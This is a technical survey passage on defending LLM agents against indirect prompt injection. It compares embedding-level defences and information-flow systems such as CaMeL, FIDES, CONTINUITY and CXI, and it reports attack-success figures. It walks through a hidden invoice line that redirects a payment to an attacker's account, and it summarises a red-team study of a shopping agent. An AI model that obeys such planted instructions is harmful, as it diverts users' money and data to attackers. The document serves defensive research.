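Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of a passage. The program can instead mark every token by changing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's first layer. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding, with a different list for each source.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead:

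```
instruction token:  E[x]
data token:         R * E[x]
```

E[x] is the normal embedding of token x. The rotation R splits its numbers into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (-b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (-1, 3). The new pair has the same length but is at a right angle to the old one. The same word therefore has different numbers in an instruction and in a data file. Text in the file can't undo this, because the program assigns the source before the model processes the text.

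Zverev and colleagues trained six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions without any attacks. Their baseline already had special delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. The table gives the average success of indirect injections, in which the command is part of the data:

| Benchmark | Delimiters and prompt | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
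| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of the original type | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, new types of attack | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ISE made little difference on three of the benchmarks and did worse than the baseline on the fourth. ASIDE improved the average on all four, but it did not improve every model. On the new types of attack, the attack success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen 3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B.

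The rotation itself seems to cause part of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens normal instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the injected command almost twice as often.

Their probes also show that a model can carry a source label and still fail to act on it. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. Yet StruQ's original type of attack succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the baseline. With ISE, the distinction was equally clear at the start but faded in later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) tries to prevent this fading by adding the source signal at intermediate layers as well.

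Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE with fixed attacks and single-exchange tasks, so their results don't show how it would fare against an attacker who optimises text to defeat it. Labelling is also harder for an agent, because its own notes and tool calls may contain material from an untrusted file, and somebody has to decide whether to label these as instructions or data.

### What the newest figures measure

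Several defences published in 2026 have faced attackers with access to the model's weights. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds each token's source into the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much one token influences another. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) attaches an annotation to a passage without writing it as ordinary tokens. *SecPO* (2026) changes the training method and keeps the model's normal structure. All three tested their defences with GCG:

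| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Origin Is All You Need*, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.71% | 1.44% |
| *Semantic Overlays*, after training against attacks | 50 of 50 cases | 7 of 50 cases |
| *SecPO*, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.7% with the older training method | 5.8% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the models, tasks and attacks differ. *Origin Is All You Need* looked for one string that would work across many cases, which is harder for the attacker than finding a separate string for each. *Semantic Overlays* used only 50 cases, so its true rate could be from 7% to 26%. Another attack succeeded slightly more often against the newer method in *SecPO* (10.6%) than against the older one (9.7%). The defences' developers ran all these tests themselves.

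Nasr and colleagues recommend that the attacker adapt during training too, and the training results in *Semantic Overlays* support this. When the developers trained against a stored collection of GCG attacks, the model learned to block those attacks but not new ones. The attack success rate fell to 28% at best and then rose again. They got better results with an attacker that changed the embeddings directly at each training step.

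Guo and colleagues also generated new attacks during training, and their 16 benchmarks included attacks by human testers. But their figure of 94.1% is an average over different kinds of conflict between instructions, not the proportion of attacks that an agent would stop. They also report that GPT-5-Mini reached the top of an internal test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in earlier evaluations. GPT-5-Mini is a small model from 2025, and its scores don't establish how newer or larger models behave.

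A test should also check what the agent did, since a model may announce an action without carrying it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo with GPT-5, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 for this reason. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent's tool calls changed the simulated environment in the way the attacker wanted.

A label that reaches the model is still worth having if it reduces the number of successful attacks without making the agent refuse too much legitimate work. But the remaining risk grows with every hostile message the agent reads. If each message had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an agent that read 100 of them would have a 63% chance of following at least one (1 - 0.99^100). By contrast, a server that requires channel binding rejects relayed logins however many times an attacker tries. A payment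 gets that kind of protection only if the program checks it outside the model.

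## Checking provenance when an agent acts

The tool call is the place to check a payment outside the model, because ordinary code can refuse the payment there, however persuasive the text that led to it. Deciding what the code should compare is difficult. In a handshake, both sides hash the same bytes, but an agent's model reads an email and writes new text, so a signature on the email doesn't cover the arguments of the call.

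### How an account number loses its signature

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this morning's invoice from Harlow Print. The amount is £840 and the supplier's account number ends in 8817. Before the supplier sent the invoice, someone hid a line in the file saying that payments now go to an account ending in 3302. If the agent relies only on signatures, the number reaches the payment call like this:

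1. The program checks the supplier's signature on the email and finds it valid.
2. The model reads the invoice and writes a call to pay £840 to the account ending in 3302.
3. The program signs the call with the agent's key.
4. The payment service checks the agent's signature and pays the attacker.

Neither signature shows how the call follows from the email. The program could search the signed email for the account number before paying, but the email contains both 3302 and 8817, so either would pass. The search would also reject a correct number that the model had converted to the international format.

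Rajagopalan and Rao suggest having a language model score how far each step has drifted from the user's original request. The user asked the agent to pay Harlow Print £840, so a wrong account number might not affect the score.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, adds that where a value's text came from matters less than what influenced the model to choose it. For example, the name of the payment tool comes from the operator's own list, but a line in a stranger's file may have caused the model to select that tool.

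The program can't determine which sentence influenced the model. It can divide the work so that it can track which text each value depends on. Otherwise, it has to treat everything the model writes as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text the model has read.

### CaMeL makes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design and extend it. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

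```
email   = find_email(sender="Harlow Print")
details = ask_isolated_model("Find account and amount", email)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter runs this program line by line. The isolated model reads the email but has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the planning model doesn't read. The hidden line in the email therefore can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the user's mailbox.

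The hidden line can still make the isolated model return 3302. To catch this, the interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary function checks these tags and allows or blocks the call. A policy that requires the account number to come from a trusted source would block this payment.

CaMeL applies the policy only when the program reaches the call. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs, with rules such as this one:

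```
AG(call_send_money -> !(recipient_tainted | amount_tainted))
```

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. The plan above breaks the rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it without opening the email. It would then describe the failing path to the planning model, which could try another plan. CaMeLoT doesn't count how often a loop repeats, so it may reject some safe plans.

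CaMeL's protection depends on a trustworthy request, correct source records and suitable policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, reports holes in CaMeL's defences, so the idea behind CaMeL may be sounder than the existing program.

### FIDES carries labels through the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES gives every message and value two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

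When the program combines values, the result's label keeps the restrictions of every input. Combining trusted text with untrusted text gives untrusted text. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. A model's output is labeled the same way, based on everything in the model's input.

One untrusted email would soon make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

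- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
- It can ask an isolated model a question about the contents and specify the form of the answer.
- It can read the contents, which makes the rest of its conversation untrusted.

Before a payment, the program checks the labels on the decision to pay and on each argument. The account number from the email is untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted one blocks the call. The policy would also block 8817, because the label describes where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

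To pay legitimate invoices, the operator can keep a list of suppliers and their accounts. The isolated model must then answer with a name from the list. The program looks up the account itself, so the money goes to account 8817 whatever the attachment contains.

FIDES can label an answer with its form, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but refuse free text. A choice among 64 suppliers carries at most six bits of information, too little for an account number or a new instruction. An attacker could still use those bits to make the agent pay the wrong supplier on the list, so whoever writes the policy also has to consider what each possible answer would do.

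Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents confidential data from flowing directly to people who may not read it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books a meeting with a lawyer only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the booking can infer that the file mentions one. The design also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that the labels on incoming data are correct. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

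### CONTINUITY follows changes between programs

A label is useful only if it reaches the final check. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that passes through several programs. A gateway approves £50 for "merchant 9", and an adapter replaces that name with a bank account number. A faulty adapter can insert an attacker's account number and sign the result. The signature shows that the adapter produced the account number, but not that the number belongs to merchant 9.

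CONTINUITY requires evidence for each change:

1. A trusted authority signs a grant that limits the task, including the tools and amounts.
2. Each program signs a receipt containing hashes of the request it received and the request it passed on.
3. If a program changes a protected field, a separate trusted party must vouch for the change. For merchant 9, a directory signs the link between the name and the account.
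4. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a permit for one exact action.
5. The payment service checks that the permit is current, unused and matches the payment.

Some fields need values from outside. A trusted validator can sign a "typed release", which lets one value from one source fill one field. In Zheng and Yang's finance example, the release may cover an amount of up to $200. It can't be reused for a different amount or for the account number.

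Zheng and Yang prove that no protected action can happen without a complete and valid chain, even if the attacker controls the model. They assume that the trusted parties' keys are safe and that every route to the action passes through the final check. They don't assume that a validator reads the invoice correctly, so if it signs the wrong amount, CONTINUITY preserves the mistake.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity checks the call itself

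Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, concentrates on the last step. The program describes the proposed action in a manifest, a fixed record of exactly what will happen, and requires three kinds of authority for it:

| Authority | What the program checks for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Field | Whether a trusted source or a suitable release supplied the account number |
| Effect | Whether the payment service will do exactly what the program authorised |
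| Invocation | Whether this payment may happen now, and only once |

All three must refer to the same manifest. The program then uses up a one-time permission and makes the payment. An email can't cause a second payment by asking the agent to try again, because the permission is gone.

When the model rewrites text, CXI keeps a record of what influenced the result. A summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, and so is a note about it in the agent's memory. If the email contains the word "approved", the agent may quote that word in a comment but can't copy it into the field that records the user's approval.

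With an open-weight model, the operator can generate a protected field in a separate step that keeps untrusted text out of the model's input. A company that rents a model through an API can control what it sends, but can't inspect how the provider processes it. In both cases, CXI's guarantee covers only tools that the program can't reach by another route, and it relies on the operator to classify every field correctly.

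### What the tests measured

AgentDojo is the most common benchmark for these systems. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another defence, includes a run of CaMeL by researchers who did not design it.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Cost |
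|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 in SecureClaw's run | 77% in its designers' test; 29 of 97 (30%) in SecureClaw's run | Nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, according to its designers |
| FIDES | None on AgentDojo with suitable policies | 8% more than a basic agent under the same checks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1 | 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when both run without checks |
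| CONTINUITY | 0 of 2,560 constructed cases | All 700 legitimate constructed cases | About 7 milliseconds per action |
| CXI | No unauthorised action | 231 of 400 programming tasks | 9 to 15 seconds per request with rented models on AgentDojo |

SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and they were comparing it with their own system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Their figure for CaMeL is therefore weak evidence of how well it can perform. But it shows that a strict defence can lose much of its usefulness when someone other than its developers sets it up.

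In the CONTINUITY test, which involved no language model, Zheng and Yang, who run the security company ZAST.AI, designed 32 types of fault and checked that their program caught them all. The result shows that the program enforces its own rules, but not how often a real attacker would succeed or how well an agent would work under those rules. The comparison with weaker versions is more informative. A version that issued a permit for the final action without checking how the programs had produced it let 81.3% of the attacks through. Binding a permit to the exact payment doesn't help if the attacker chose that payment before the permit was issued.

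The CXI figures separate what the models proposed from what the program allowed. In one test, open-weight models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and instructions explaining the rules reduced this to 67. None of these proposals led to an unauthorised action. Of the 169 failures on the programming tasks, 73 were replies that the program couldn't interpret and 61 were proposals without the necessary authorisation. In the other 35, the agent had permission to act but didn't complete the task.

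AgentDojo can also count a harmless answer as a successful attack. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent correctly booked hotel A but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended hotel B. The benchmark recorded a success for the attacker because the answer contained hotel B's name.

### Signing one purchase

Instead of deciding whether a value is trustworthy, the program can ask the user to approve the exact action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, does this with signed statements called mandates. In the first version, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

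1. The shop signs a cart that lists the items, the price and the payment details.
2. The user's device displays the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control.
3. The user confirms, and the device signs a hash of the cart and the payment details. This is the cart mandate.
4. The companies that process the payment can check that it matches what the shop and the user signed.

If the agent changes the price or the shop afterwards, the hash no longer matches. The signature covers only this purchase, just as Alice's second signature tied "Yes, go ahead" to one question.

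A user who will be away can sign an intent mandate in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for no more than £200. The mandate sets limits but leaves the choice of tickets to the agent, so an attacker who influences the agent can steer it to any purchase within those limits.

*Whispers of Wealth*, a red-team study from January 2026, tested two attacks on a shopping agent built on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, instructions hidden in product information made the agent rank the attacker's product higher. The second made the agent reveal the user's private data. Neither attack required a forged signature, because the first changed what the agent offered before the user signed anything and the second didn't involve a purchase.

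AP2 is for buying from shops that support it, so an ordinary emailed invoice has no signed cart. If Harlow Print issued a signed cart, the agent could forward it unchanged, and the model would never have to copy the account number. For an ordinary invoice, a program can use only the second half of the design, in which the user's device displays the payee, account and amount, and signs them if the user agrees.

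### The invoice under each scheme

The table shows what happens to the account number in four set-ups. In the last row, a faulty program replaces the number after the main check but before the payment.

| Situation | Signatures only | Labels, with the account from the email | Labels, with the account from a supplier list | Signed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, 8817 | Supplier paid | Payment blocked | Supplier paid | Supplier paid after the user signs |
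| Altered invoice, 3302 | Attacker paid | Payment blocked | Supplier paid | Attacker paid, unless the user notices |
| Genuine invoice from a new supplier | Supplier paid | Payment blocked | Payment blocked | Supplier paid after the user signs |
| Account replaced after the check | Attacker paid | No payment to alter | Attacker paid, unless a later check covers the change | Payment service rejects the payment |

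A supplier list works best for routine invoices and should be combined with signed approval for the exceptions. When a new supplier sends an invoice, the label stops the payment and the program asks the user. The user can telephone the supplier to confirm the account details, and the signature then prevents anyone from changing them. In the supplier-list design, the amount also comes from the email, so it needs a limit or the user's approval.

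### When outside text has to steer the action

For many useful requests, an agent can't plan its tool calls in advance. If a user asks it to complete today's to-do list, it has to read the list before it can choose its tools. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. A data-independent task, such as sending the three latest emails to a colleague, needs the same tool calls whatever the data contains.

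CaMeL can put alternatives into its plan, but it has to foresee them, which is difficult when an agent operates a whole computer by clicking and typing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

Human approval recovers only part of the lost task completion. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test another system of limits, reports that task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the program refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approval.

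Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES. In practice, companies don't let an unprotected agent act freely but make it ask a person before anything consequential. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose model knows the policies and can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, they found:

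| Agent | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that always asks | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

This supports their argument that labels can save people work. But they assumed that a person would approve every necessary action on a successful task, and no real people took part. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels also can't replace approvals that guard against the model's own mistakes.

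### Rules for releasing data

Someone has to set the rules for which outside values may fill which fields, and small differences in these rules have large effects. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two sets of rules on the same enforcement program. The agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks with the FIDES rules and 62.5% with rules based on the origin of each value.

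A policy can be so strict that it blocks legitimate work or so loose that it allows attacks. Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 kinds of action had to classify 149 fields, and his first audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe. The problems included missing limits on where a released value could go and approvals written in ordinary language. He argues that any secure agent requires this work and that CXI makes it visible. CXI also rejects any field without a classification, so an omission blocks an action instead of allowing it. The audit covered only his own policies, and another company would have to repeat it for its own tools.

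Nikolaou and colleagues can use a language model to translate requirements from plain English into formal rules. Ordinary code then rejects rules that mention nonexistent tools. This check can't catch a well-formed rule that differs from what the user intended, so a person should still read the rules that protect money or private data.

### People who approve without reading

People who are frequently asked for approval learn to click "yes". Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and they mainly address it by asking less often. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a source instead of each action. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task.

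The same shortcut makes a careless click more dangerous. Once the user endorses an email, the program treats everything in it as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. Endorsement therefore suits a short message that the user has read in full. Approving each payment separately is safer for a long attachment.

With FIDES and PRUDENTIA, ordinary code decides when approval is necessary, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the request. The attacker may still influence what the user sees. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the request show where each value came from, but leave the screen design to later work. For the altered invoice, a useful screen would show that the account number came from an attachment and differs from the one the user paid last month. If the screen only displayed "Approve payment to Harlow Print?", the user wouldn't see that the account number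 had changed.

### Tasks that fit

These checks work well when the user or operator can fix the steps and destinations, and outside text supplies only content. For example, an agent can summarise a stranger's report for a named colleague, file receipts in a chosen folder or pay known suppliers up to a limit. In WASP, a test of agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for any approvals. The legitimate tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never needed to read untrusted text to choose its next action.

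If outside text must supply one important value, such as a new supplier's account number, the agent can ask the user to sign that value and do the rest itself. Provenance checks work poorly for open-ended browsing and for requests to follow the instructions in a document, because almost every step depends on text that somebody else wrote. For these tasks, an operator can give the agent read-only tools or have a person review its changes before they take effect.
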